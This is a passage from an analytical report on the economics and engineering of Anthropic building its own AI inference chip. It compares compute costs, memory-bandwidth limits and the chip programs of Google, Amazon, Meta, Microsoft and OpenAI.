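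A new chip would be slow to relieve this shortage, though. Anthropic was still hiring its designers in August 2026, and the chip would also need manufacturing capacity and HBM, which other chip companies want too. A custom design helps most if a factory with spare capacity can make it, which may be part of Samsung's appeal. Long-term contracts are quicker, so the shortage is a good reason to sign them early and a weaker reason to design a chip. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to replace its short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity through Anthropic Direct.

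### Better terms from sellers

A buyer with its own chip may get a better price on a seller's chips even if it hardly uses its own. Suppose a seller charges $100 for a chip that costs $25 to produce, and the buyer could get the same work from its own chip for $80. The seller still makes a good profit at $79, so it would rather cut its price than lose the order. The buyer then saves $21 per chip without manufacturing anything.

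Small price cuts would be enough. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, so an average cut of 1.25% would save half a billion dollars a year. A 1% cut to the Broadcom leases alone would be worth $1.6 billion, but Anthropic has already signed those leases, so a new chip could only help it negotiate later ones.

An in-house chip helps Anthropic bargain only if sellers believe it is a real alternative to theirs. A team of fifteen people without a finished chip gives it little leverage, and a tested chip with a manufacturing contract would give it more. Even a good alternative counts for less during a shortage, when a seller can offer the same chips to someone else at full price. Anthropic also has some leverage already because it can move work among four chip families, so a fifth would improve its position by less than the second did.

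No evidence has appeared that Anthropic has received better terms because of its chip project. In *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, Liu (2026) expects the project to influence what Anthropic buys and perhaps how it divides its orders among custom-chip vendors. That would give vendors a reason to compete for the business, which could lower prices, though Liu predicts only a change in orders.

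### The case for only buying

Reuters's sources said in April that Anthropic might only buy chips, and there is a strong case that it should have. Large sellers can spread design costs over far more chips. If Anthropic spent $1.5 billion on designs and made 200,000 chips, design would add $7,500 to the cost of each. For a seller that spent three times as much and sold five million, design would add only $900 per chip. That seller could afford a larger team, more testing and better software, and still have a lower design cost per chip.

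A buyer can also wait to see which chips turn out well. If one seller's new chip is late or disappointing, Anthropic can order more from another, while the seller bears the loss on the failed design. Anthropic's orchestration software already gives the company much of the benefit of having several chips to choose from. Anthropic can also influence a supplier's design without paying for all of it, as it did with Trainium2.

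Because of its long contracts, Anthropic can save money with its own chip only on capacity it has not yet ordered. Kahn notes that the company owes much of its committed spending no matter how much its models are used. If it moved work off a TPU it had already leased for five years, it would pay for both chips and save nothing. Its total purchase commitments had reached about $895 billion by early November.

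Engineers' time may be an even better argument for buying. If better software made all of Anthropic's chips 5% more efficient, that would be worth $2 billion on spending of $40 billion a year. A new chip that saved 20% on a tenth of the work would be worth $0.8 billion, before the cost of designing it. If the same scarce engineers could do either job, they should work on the software first. Anthropic also brought its computing costs down from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026 without a chip of its own, according to Rijo. Most of that drop came from rapidly growing sales, though, and the share rose again to nearly 60% in the third quarter with the expensive short-term capacity.

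Buying makes most sense for a company with modest or uncertain needs, but Anthropic's needs are large and growing. Its contracts do not cover all of that growth, so it will have to order more capacity. It can also hire chip designers without taking many people away from its software. If the project failed completely after $1.5 billion, Anthropic would have lost less than 4% of a year's computing costs at the third-quarter rate. If the chip worked and handled a quarter of that computing at a 10% saving, it would save about $1 billion a year. On these figures, designing a chip is a reasonable bet, provided that Anthropic keeps buying from others until its own chip is proven, and compares it with the cheapest chip available rather than with Nvidia's.

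## What could a chip designed for Claude do better?

To beat the newest TPU or Trainium by 10% or 20%, Anthropic's own chip would probably have to suit Claude better than they do. Anthropic wants to achieve this by co-design. Normally a company buys a chip made for many customers and adapts its models and software to it. In SiliconANGLE's example, such a chip may have slightly more or slightly less memory than a model needs. Extra memory wastes money, and too little forces the buyer to spread the model over another chip. With co-design, the designers can adjust both the chip's memory and the model's size to fit each other.

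### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference begins with prefill, the phase in which the model processes the customer's prompt. Because the whole prompt is available at once, the chip can process its tokens together and use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. A prompt of thousands of tokens requires so much multiplication that the speed of the chip's multiplying units usually determines how long prefill takes.

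In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer. The chip has to fetch the weights again for each token, so memory speed is usually the limit. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, write that prefill resembles training, but decode is so different from training that GPUs and TPUs run it inefficiently. As of January 2026, nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference.

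### How many requests keep a chip busy?

Suppose each weight takes up one byte. With two operations per weight for each token, a chip that handles a batch of B requests together performs about 2B operations for every byte of weights it reads. A chip that can do F operations a second, with a memory that delivers M bytes a second, is in balance when

2B = F / M

With a smaller batch, the multiplying units wait for the memory. With a larger one, the memory waits for the multiplying units.

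For example, Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has a peak speed of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of about 7.37 terabytes a second, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. That is 626 operations per byte, so the chip is in balance at about 313 requests.

Claude's size is not public, so this example uses a model with 100 billion weights, all of them active for every token. Ironwood needs about 13.6 milliseconds to read the weights, and in that time it can produce one token for each request. With a single request, the chip would produce 74 tokens a second and use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. With 313 requests at once, it would produce 23,000 tokens a second, and each request would still get 74.

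Ironwood is fairly typical. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) calculates the same ratio as 412 operations per byte for Nvidia's H200, 493 for AMD's MI300X and 591 for Nvidia's H100. Memory has been falling behind for years. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

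### The memory each request needs

The calculation so far leaves out the key-value cache. The model stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read or written, so it does not have to recompute them. All requests share the weights, but each has its own cache, except for the part that covers any opening text it shares with other requests.

Suppose the imaginary model has 50 layers and stores 8 keys and 8 values per token in each layer. If each key or value is a list of 128 one-byte numbers, that comes to 2 × 50 × 8 × 128 bytes, or about 100 kilobytes per token. A request with 10,000 tokens of context, such as a long document or part of a program, needs a cache of about 1 gigabyte.

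Ironwood's memory holds about 206 gigabytes. Once the weights are loaded, only about 100 such requests fit, far fewer than 313. For each new token, the chip has to read both the weights and the caches, 200 gigabytes in all, which takes 27 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes little more than 4 milliseconds.

| Work on one Ironwood chip | Reading memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One token for 1 request, cache ignored | 13.6 ms | 0.04 ms |
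| One token for 313 requests, caches ignored | 13.6 ms | 13.6 ms |
| One token for 100 requests with 10,000 tokens of context each | 27 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Prefill of one 10,000-token prompt | 13.6 ms | 433 ms |

(These are best cases at the chip's peak speeds, and they leave out the arithmetic on the cache itself, which is small in this example during decode.)

A larger memory would let the chip process more requests at once, but it would not keep the multiplying units busy if contexts are long. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.043 milliseconds, and in that time the chip can read 0.32 gigabytes from memory, the cache of about 3,200 tokens. If the average request has more context than that, each additional request adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so the multiplying units are idle part of the time at any batch size. Many people use Claude to work on large programs, so long contexts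 are probably common.

### Mixtures of experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Suppose the imaginary model had a trillion weights in total and still used 100 billion per token. It would need at least five Ironwood chips just to hold the weights. A large batch would use nearly all the experts, so the chips would read ten times as many weights for the same amount of arithmetic. The batch would then need about 3,130 requests, instead of 313, for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights.

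DeepSeek-R1, a freely available Chinese model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Yuan and Long report that a server with eight H100s runs it at about 0.6% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. DeepSeek spread the model over 144 GPUs, gathered requests from thousands of users, and reached 20–25% of peak.

Anthropic has enough customers to do the same, so a special chip would save it less than the single-server figure suggests. Yuan and Long argue for a commercial chip with slower, cheaper memory and much less arithmetic capacity, but they intend it for smaller operators. They estimate that it produces a million tokens for about $12, compared with $0.26 on a cluster of 96 GPUs.

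### What a chip designer can change

A chip meant for decode could have fewer multiplying units. In the 100-request example, the arithmetic could take six times as long without delaying the answer. But in *SPAD*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) simulated Nvidia's H100 running a 176-billion-weight model and found that halving the chip's arithmetic capacity slowed decode by 22%. They then designed a decode chip that kept 97% of the H100's decode speed with a 28% lower power rating.

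That chip would cost only about 12% less to make than an H100. Zhang and colleagues estimate $907 for the processor and its memory, compared with $1,035 for the H100, and HBM accounts for $720 of each. Removing multiplying units therefore saves more power than money, but the power savings may matter more to Anthropic because power limits how many chips a data center can hold.

The larger saving in their design comes from prefill, which does not need such fast memory. Their prefill chip uses the cheaper memory found in graphics cards, costs 52% less than an H100, and is on average 8% faster at prefill. In simulations based on recorded requests to chatbots and coding tools, a cluster with both kinds of chip provided the same service with hardware that cost 19–41% less.

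With separate chips, each request's cache has to move from the prefill chip to the decode chip. At 50 gigabytes a second, the speed that Zhang and colleagues assume for each chip's link, a 1-gigabyte cache takes 20 milliseconds to move, less than the time for one token in the example. Choosing the right number of each chip is harder. If the example's answers are 500 tokens long, each request uses 0.43 seconds of a chip's time for prefill and about 0.14 seconds for decode, so the operator needs three prefill chips for every decode chip. If customers started sending shorter prompts or asking for longer answers, some of the prefill chips would sit idle.

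*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) supports this caution. In its simulations, specialized chips for each phase raised output by up to 2.06 times on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps. But splitting the phases was worthwhile only when prefill made up a large part of the work. Claude often does agentic work with long contexts, but a service that stores the cache between steps avoids much of the repeated prefill.

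#### Smaller numbers

A designer can also build the chip for smaller number formats. If each weight takes half a byte (four bits) instead of a full byte, the memory delivers the weights in half the time and, in the example, has 50 gigabytes more room for caches. The multiplying units can also be smaller and faster. But four bits can represent only 16 different values.

Ron Diamant, the chief architect of Trainium, explained one remedy, called microscaling, in a talk (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). To fit a list of numbers into a small format, software usually scales the whole list so that the largest number still fits. If one number is 100 times larger than the others, the rest end up at or near zero. Microscaling divides the list into small groups and scales each separately, so an unusually large number affects only its own group. Trainium3 has special circuits for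 this.

Faster matrix multiplication left the multiplying units idle while the chip computed softmax, the step that sets how much weight the model gives each earlier token. Softmax took longer because it needs more precise numbers, so Diamant's team also gave Trainium3 an instruction that computes it four times faster. Chip designers can find such bottlenecks only if they know which operations the model will use and in what proportions.

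#### Memory on the chip and links between chips

Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for reinforcement learning and serving models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications needed to repeat the Ironwood calculation. With half-byte weights, the 8t is in balance at about 483 requests and the 8i at about 294. The 8i has 20% less peak arithmetic than the 8t but about 30% more memory bandwidth. It also has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so even with one-byte weights it could hold about 188 of the example's requests and produce roughly 50% more tokens than Ironwood.

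The unconfirmed October report on Anthropic's chip gave its speed as 4,000 trillion operations a second but didn't give its memory bandwidth. If its memory were as fast as the 8i's, the chip would be in balance at about 233 requests with one-byte weights, a quarter fewer than Ironwood.

The 8i also has 384 megabytes of SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself. That is three times as much as Ironwood has. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google chose this amount to suit the caches of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. One chip's SRAM could hold only about 3,800 tokens of the example's cache, but a large model runs on many chips, and each holds part of the cache.

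Links between chips matter most for mixtures of experts, because the experts sit on different chips and the system has to send each token to the right ones. The messages are small and frequent, so Ma and Patterson consider the delay on each link more important than how much data it can carry. *LIMINAL* (2025) similarly counts the time chips spend waiting for one another among the limits on decode, alongside memory bandwidth, memory capacity and arithmetic.

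Earlier TPUs are connected in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are joined. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip passes through 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 links. Google gave the 8i a new arrangement that needs at most seven, and says this cuts delays by up to half when chips exchange a lot of data.

Google says the 8i delivers up to 80% more inference performance per dollar than Ironwood. That is Google's own best case, for large mixture-of-experts models that have to answer quickly, and some of the gain comes from newer technology that any new chip would have. Specialization alone probably contributed much less than 80%.

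*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single design dominates because requirements such as memory bandwidth and memory capacity conflict. For example, Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory the way HBM is stacked. The stacked flash would hold about ten times as much as HBM, which suits a huge mixture of experts, but it responds slowly and wears out if the chip writes to it often, so the caches would still need ordinary memory. Anthropic could choose the compromise that suits Claude, whereas a company that makes chips for everyone has to choose one that suits most of its customers.

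### What model designers can change in return

Shrinking the cache for each token may help more than any change to the chip. If the imaginary model stored 50 kilobytes per token instead of 100, Ironwood could hold 200 requests instead of 100. It would still read 200 gigabytes per step, so it would produce twice as many tokens in the same 27 milliseconds.

Model designers already shrink the cache by letting several parts of the attention calculation share the same keys and values. In the example, 64 parts share 8 sets, and the cache would be eight times as large if each part had its own. DeepSeek's models go further and store the keys and values in compressed form. Either method can make the model slightly worse, so designers need to know how much speed they would gain on the actual chip.

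They can also choose dimensions that fit the multiplying units. Trainium2 multiplies matrices in blocks of 128 by 128, so a matrix 130 columns wide needs two blocks and leaves almost half of the space empty. They can match the number of experts to the number of chips that have fast links to one another, and train the model to work well with 4-bit weights.

A more radical change would be for the model to stop writing one token at a time. *A3C3* (2026), on designing algorithms and chips together, argues that faster inference requires rethinking decode. Diffusion models, for example, produce a whole passage at once, then refine it in several rounds. Unlike the other trends Ma and Patterson discuss, this approach requires more arithmetic but no improvement in memory, according to them.

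Most of these changes do not require Anthropic to have its own chip. It could fit Claude's cache and dimensions to a TPU just as well, so a custom chip would add only the gains that come from changing the hardware too. Claude will also have to keep running on four other chip families. If Anthropic chose dimensions that suited only its own chip, Claude might run more slowly on the others, which would still handle most of the work for years.

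### Will Claude still fit the chip when it arrives?

A chip's designers have to guess what models will look like when the chip goes into use and for several years afterward. Vahdat writes that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google foresaw the demand for inference chips several years before it announced the 8i. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño took only nine months to design. But manufacturing, testing and installation take more time, and the chip then has to stay useful long enough to repay its cost.

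Chip designers can fail to plan for how large models will become, as happened at two American companies, Groq and Cerebras. About a decade ago, both designed chips that kept all their data in SRAM, which is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space. Language models soon became too large for this, and both companies had to add external memory, according to Ma and Patterson. Yuan and Long calculate that DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1,700 of Groq's chips just to hold its weights, even at half a byte per weight. Both companies' chips are still very good at answering a single user quickly.

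Zhang and colleagues tested how well their less extreme design would handle different models and requests. They simulated clusters of prefill and decode chips sized for BLOOM, a 2022 model, and ran two 2024 models on them: Llama 3, which shares its keys and values, and DeepSeek-V2, a mixture of experts with a compressed cache. The clusters still cost 22–43% less than H100s that could do the same work. When they kept the model but swapped coding requests for chatbot conversations, or the reverse, the saving fell to 11–23%.

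This is encouraging, but the design was cautious. Each chip could run either phase, and the researchers moved chips between phases when the work changed. In one test, eight machines meant for prefill had to help with decode. Both 2024 models also generated one token at a time. If Anthropic switched to a method like diffusion, a chip with few multiplying units would not have enough of them for the new model.

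Anthropic has an advantage over a chip seller because it knows what its researchers are working on, so it can reserve extra memory for a larger cache that it expects to need in two years. But research often takes unexpected turns, and a company with billions of dollars' worth of specialized chips might hesitate to adopt a better model that runs badly on them. The safest first chip would therefore favor memory but still run almost any model, as both of Google's new TPUs can. It would give up some of the possible gain from specialization.

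### Competing with chips that already suit Claude

Anthropic already gets some of the benefits of co-design from Amazon. In April 2026, Amazon wrote that its chip designers were in contact with Anthropic's engineers almost every day, about everything from small optimizations to major architectural decisions for future chips.

Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's inference work on Trainium, described some of the gains in December 2025, at the same conference as Diamant. Most of Claude's traffic then ran on Trainium2. His team made the attention calculation 13% faster by reorganizing how the chip moved data between two of its memories. The chips can also send results from one SRAM to another without going through HBM, which shortens the wait for each token. With such improvements, the demonstration program Gray discussed kept the matrix unit about 60% busy on Trainium2 and over 90% busy on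 Trainium3. One program can't represent all of Claude's workload, but a new chip could improve very little on 90% by keeping its matrix unit busier. It would need faster memory, lower power use or a lower price to have an advantage.

Anthropic has a somewhat stronger case for its own chip when the alternative is Google's TPU. Google designed the eighth generation with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Vahdat describes the chips as "Co-designed for Gemini", Google's competitor to Claude. They will suit Claude well wherever the two models are alike. Where Claude differs, Anthropic can ask for changes, but to explain why it needs those changes, it would have to tell a competitor something about its future models. With its own team, Anthropic could keep more of these plans to itself, although a design partner would still learn some of them.

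Zhang and colleagues' savings of 19–41% come from simulations and are relative to the H100, a chip from 2022. A chip designed for Claude would probably gain less over a TPU that Google has already specialized for serving models. A delay could also erase the gain. Google announced Ironwood and the 8i about a year apart, and if performance per dollar kept rising by 80% a year, a delay of little more than five months would cancel out a 30% advantage.

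## How have other companies' own chips turned out?

Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all designed AI chips for their own work, and their results give some idea of whether Anthropic's new team can deliver a good chip on time. Google and Amazon succeeded over many years, while Meta and Microsoft have had mixed results. OpenAI, the company most like Anthropic, had a promising first chip that was still in testing in August 2026.

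### Google and Amazon

Google began running its first TPU in its data centers in 2015, about 15 months after starting work on it. That chip was fairly simple and could only do inference, but the second generation, which followed in 2017, could also train models. Google used TPUs in its own products for about three years before renting any to cloud customers, so the early chips did not need outside buyers. The research firm TrendForce describes Google's use of its own chips as relatively high. Google is now on its eighth generation, and outside companies such as Anthropic order hundreds of thousands of TPUs.

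Amazon got its chip designers by buying the Israeli start-up Annapurna Labs in 2015. Tech Brew (2026) dates the Trainium line to 2020. Five years later, in its second generation, Trainium was handling most of Claude's traffic. Anthropic is probably the largest user, although OpenAI's commitment is also large. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so Anthropic may not have chosen the chip for its quality alone.

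### Meta

Meta first tested an inference chip on a small scale, but dropped it because it performed poorly and in 2022 turned to Nvidia for billions of dollars' worth of GPUs, according to Dataconomy. In 2023 Meta presented a new family of chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). By March 2026, it had hundreds of thousands of these chips doing inference for the posts and ads on its apps (Meta, 2026). It called them much more cost efficient than general-purpose chips for this work, but gave no figures.

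Most of this work is different from running Claude. A recommendation model selects which posts and ads a person sees by looking up stored lists of numbers that represent users, posts and ads. These lookups are small and scattered, so the model needs plenty of memory, but that memory can be slower than a language model's. Meta has also tested MTIA with its Llama language models, and it designed three coming generations, the MTIA 400, 450 and 500, for every kind of AI work. Even so, *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, October 2026) still described MTIA as a family built for ranking and recommendation, which Meta uses alongside millions of Nvidia GPUs.

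Meta had more trouble with a chip for training large models. In February 2026 The Information reported that the company had scrapped Olympus, its most advanced training chip, after design problems. Molla adds in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* that Meta signed chip deals with Nvidia and AMD in the meantime.

*Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) gives more detail, partly from unnamed current and former employees. In 2025 Meta spent more than $2.5 billion on Rivos, a start-up whose GPU design it wanted to use in Olympus. Meta then cancelled Olympus because the packaging and surrounding system were too ambitious and the software was far from ready. A replacement called Phoebe should reach tape-out in 2028, but some employees think Meta could eventually cancel that too.

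Through Rivos, Meta also gained engineers who could manage manufacturing and testing without a partner like Broadcom. Ma and colleagues estimate that Meta could have built such a team from scratch for perhaps $100 million a year. This estimate is useful for Anthropic, which wants its own staff to direct the suppliers that do this work, and it is far more than fifteen engineers would cost.

Meta has even had problems with customized versions of other companies' hardware. It ordered Nvidia's GB200 servers with one GPU for each central processor instead of the usual two, because recommendation models need more processing and memory from the central processor. Ma and colleagues calculate that these servers cost 14% more to own and run than the standard version and were much worse value for language models. They expect the same problem with Meta's version of AMD's MI450, which has half the processing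 silicon and memory stacks of the standard chip. Anthropic is less likely to have this problem, since nearly all its computing is for one family of models.

The main MTIA line seems to be in better shape. In July 2026, Curry (2026) reported in *Meta’s Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting* that Meta's fourth chip had done well in early tests and would be in data centers by September, ahead of schedule. A day later, Wang (2026) wrote in *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts* that Meta would begin manufacturing a chip called Iris in September. The two articles are probably about the same chip. If so, one of them is wrong about what will happen in September, because a chip takes months to get from the start of manufacture to a data center.

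### Microsoft

Microsoft introduced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in 2023. It had designed the chip for image processing rather than generative AI, and in mid-2025 the chip still ran none of the company's AI services, according to BeBeez's summary of a report by The Information. Microsoft also planned a training chip but scrapped it in early 2024.

Microsoft's next chip, code-named Braga, was due in 2025. That June, three people involved told The Information that it was at least six months late and would perform well below Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which were already on sale. Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) repeated both claims. According to The Decoder, one cause of the trouble was that Microsoft added features OpenAI had asked for, and the design then became unstable in simulations. Managers still refused to move the deadline,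 and a wave of engineers resigned.

Braga reached data centers in January 2026 under the name Maia 200. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) reported that TSMC was making the chips and that Microsoft was installing them in Iowa, with Phoenix next. Microsoft's *Maia 200* says its engineers had AI models running on the chip within days of receiving the first packaged part. eWeek's *Microsoft Introduces Maia 200, Its Most Powerful AI Chip Yet* reports that Microsoft claims 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. The same work would then cost about 23% less, slightly better than the 20% saving in the most favorable break-even case for Anthropic. However, this is Microsoft's own figure, and it depends on which hardware the company used for comparison.

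### OpenAI's nine-month chip

OpenAI also develops language models, needs more computing than it can get, and had never made a chip before. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, told Lorica (2026) in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* that the project began when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, decided that infrastructure would set it apart from competitors. They wanted cheaper inference and had already talked to several chip start-ups. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design 10 gigawatts' worth of chips, which Broadcom would install in racks between late 2026 and the end of 2029.

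The companies presented the first chip, Jalapeño, on June 24, 2026. OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking. The electronics company Celestica worked on the boards and racks, and TSMC manufactures the processor.

OpenAI (2026) said in its June announcement that it had taken Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, probably the fastest development of any advanced high-performance custom chip. A summary line in the same announcement gives nine months from design "to production", but mass production had not begun by June. The nine months also leave out the early planning. OpenAI's engineers counted from the first code describing the chip's logic in their August talk at the Hot Chips industry conference,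 according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). They had worked out the basic concept in late 2024. In their SemiAnalysis article *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

Sixteen months is still very fast, and OpenAI partly credits its own models. They helped its engineers try out designs, check them and improve the arithmetic circuits. They also helped cut the area of the unit that multiplies matrices by 10%. The engineers could keep making major changes until the day they froze the logic code. But OpenAI has not said how long the work would have taken without AI. All About Industries' *Jalapeño OpenAI and Broadcom Unveil First Jointly Developed AI Chip* points out that Broadcom's experience and its stock of reusable designs probably saved time too.

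### How fast is Jalapeño?

On August 25, OpenAI published measurements on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark of how efficiently a system serves a model. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three freely available models and divided each result by the chip's rated power: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for its GB300.

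| Model | Compared with | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Jalapeño's output per kilowatt, relative to Nvidia | Jalapeño's output per chip, relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 times | 1.11 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 times | 0.83 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 times | 0.77 times |

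(The figures per kilowatt come from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) and count the tokens of prompts and answers together. Multiplying them by each chip's rated power gives the comparison per chip.)

Jalapeño's advantage is therefore power efficiency. On the two larger models, one Nvidia GB300 does more work than one Jalapeño but has twice the power rating. A company that has run out of electricity for its data centers would prefer Jalapeño, but one that is short of chips would get more work from the same number of GB300s.

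Jalapeño also answers faster, completing a DeepSeek R1 request in 1.65 seconds, compared with 5.99 seconds on the GB300. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 when each user gets 169 tokens a second. But that is the GB300's top speed, which it reaches only by serving very few requests at once, so few operators would run it that way.

SemiAnalysis staff watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues add that the benchmark is fairly easy. They had no results from their harder test, which imitates agents working through many steps with long contexts, as Claude often does.

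They also consider Blackwell the wrong competitor, because Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use the latest generation of HBM, as Jalapeño does, and were already starting to ship. When they compared Jalapeño with Rubin's July results, it produced more tokens per megawatt but almost the same number per dollar. The Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Shan and colleagues estimate that this makes each token three to five times cheaper, and OpenAI had not yet used it in the Jalapeño tests. If it works as well on Jalapeño, OpenAI will save a great deal. Without it, the chip would save nothing over Rubin, even though OpenAI pays Broadcom's lower margin instead of Nvidia's.

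#### A chip for any language model

Little of Jalapeño's measured advantage can come from fitting the chip to OpenAI's own models. DeepSeek made one of the three models in the test, the Chinese company Moonshot made another, and OpenAI designed none of the three together with the chip. Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño a general inference chip and reject the common description of it as specialized for OpenAI. OpenAI says the advantage was even larger on its own most advanced models, but has published no numbers for them.

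Jalapeño's engineers gave it fast memory relative to its arithmetic speed. Each second, it can perform 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations and read 15.4 terabytes. With half-byte weights, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 218 simultaneous requests, compared with 294 for Google's TPU 8i. Jalapeño handles both prefill and decode, turning off the parts that each phase does not need. The engineers decided against separate chips because the balance of work between the two phases keeps changing.

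This is encouraging for Anthropic, since a new team can evidently do well with a chip that runs almost any language model. But it is less encouraging for co-design, because if most of the gain comes from suiting language models in general, Google and Nvidia can offer much of it to every customer.

### When will Jalapeño be in service?

At the end of August, OpenAI had only engineering samples and was still testing whether the chip was ready for mass production. It planned to install a limited number of systems by the end of 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect most of the first chips to come out of production at the end of 2027. A revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was already being made in August.

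The first installations will be small. OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, or 1% of the 10 gigawatts in the Broadcom agreement. A pair of racks with 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run about 80,000 chips. Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*, presumably to run OpenAI's models in its own data centers. Ho told Axios that OpenAI needed too many Jalapeños itself to sell them to others, and that it would keep using chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras.

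OpenAI's schedule gives a rough idea of Anthropic's. OpenAI took about 16 months to get from its first hires to tape-out. If it keeps to its plan, it will start using its chips after about 30 months and have most of the first ones after about 42. If Anthropic started in August 2026 and worked at the same pace, it would reach tape-out in December 2027, use its first chips in early 2029 and get most of them around early 2030. It could be faster, because AI models have improved since 2025 and Anthropic had already begun early work by July. It could also be slower, because it had only 15 people in November.

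### Why some programs did better

| Company | First AI chip | Newest chip | Use of its own chips | Known setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, 2015 | Eighth-generation TPUs | Its own products and cloud customers, including Anthropic | None in these sources |
| Amazon | Inferentia, 2019 | Trainium3 | Cloud customers; over a million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic | None in these sources |
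| Meta | MTIA, presented in 2023 | MTIA 300 in production in March 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of chips, mainly for posts and ads | Dropped an early inference chip; cancelled Olympus |
| Microsoft | Maia 100, 2023 | Maia 200 | Installation began in January 2026 | First chip hardly used; training chip cancelled; second chip late |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, 2026 | The same | Testing only in August 2026 | None in these sources |

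All five companies need enormous amounts of computing, so demand alone cannot explain why some of their chips turned out better than others. A chip also has to suit work the company will still have when the chip is ready. Meta always has posts and ads to rank, and it has used MTIA steadily for that work. Microsoft designed Maia 100 for images, but by the time the chip was ready, the company mostly needed to run language models. Anthropic will certainly have a Claude model to run in 2029, but nobody knows how much it will resemble today's.

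First chips usually disappoint, but experience over several generations helped Google and Amazon. Lorica, who has followed chip start-ups for years, treats a company's first chip as a "freebie pass". Jalapeño's test results are an exception, but a single exception may owe a lot to luck or an unusually good team. Anthropic has gained some experience by hiring Salek, who worked on Google's chips, and Chan, who worked on OpenAI's.

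A partner like Broadcom can also supply experience, as it did for Google and OpenAI, but it cannot make up for a poor choice of what to build. Meta works with Broadcom too, and still changed direction repeatedly.

Software may matter more. Olympus ended partly because its software wasn't ready. OpenAI, by contrast, used its Codex coding agent to get three models it had not originally planned for running fast on Jalapeño within two months. For some parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by OpenAI's experts. Anthropic could probably do something similar with Claude, which would remove one of the usual obstacles to a new chip.

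Training chips have been riskier than inference chips. Meta and Microsoft each cancelled a training chip, while Google, Amazon and OpenAI all began with inference. Although Meta also dropped an inference chip, and its MTIA 300 trains recommendation models, the overall record favors starting with inference, as Anthropic seems to be doing.

### Failures that companies do not announce

These cases probably make designing a chip look easier than it is, because companies present their successes at conferences but rarely announce abandoned designs. Microsoft scrapped its training chip in early 2024, but The Information reported this more than a year later. The same publication broke the news about Olympus. Google and Amazon may have abandoned designs that the press never reported, and other companies may have ended whole programs before the public heard of them.

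Meta and Microsoft could withstand their failures because they kept buying GPUs and had money for another attempt. Anthropic is in a similar position, with four other chip families and plenty of cash. But counting on its first design for capacity in any particular year would be unwise, because even companies that now have working chips of their own often needed a second or third attempt.

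## How is such a chip designed, and how much of the work can Claude do?

A failed first chip is costly partly because the company must repeat some of the slowest stages of the project. Anthropic's program manager job ad gave no dates for these stages, so the durations below are rough, typical figures for a large AI chip. The stages before tape-out overlap, so the whole project takes less time than the sum of these durations.
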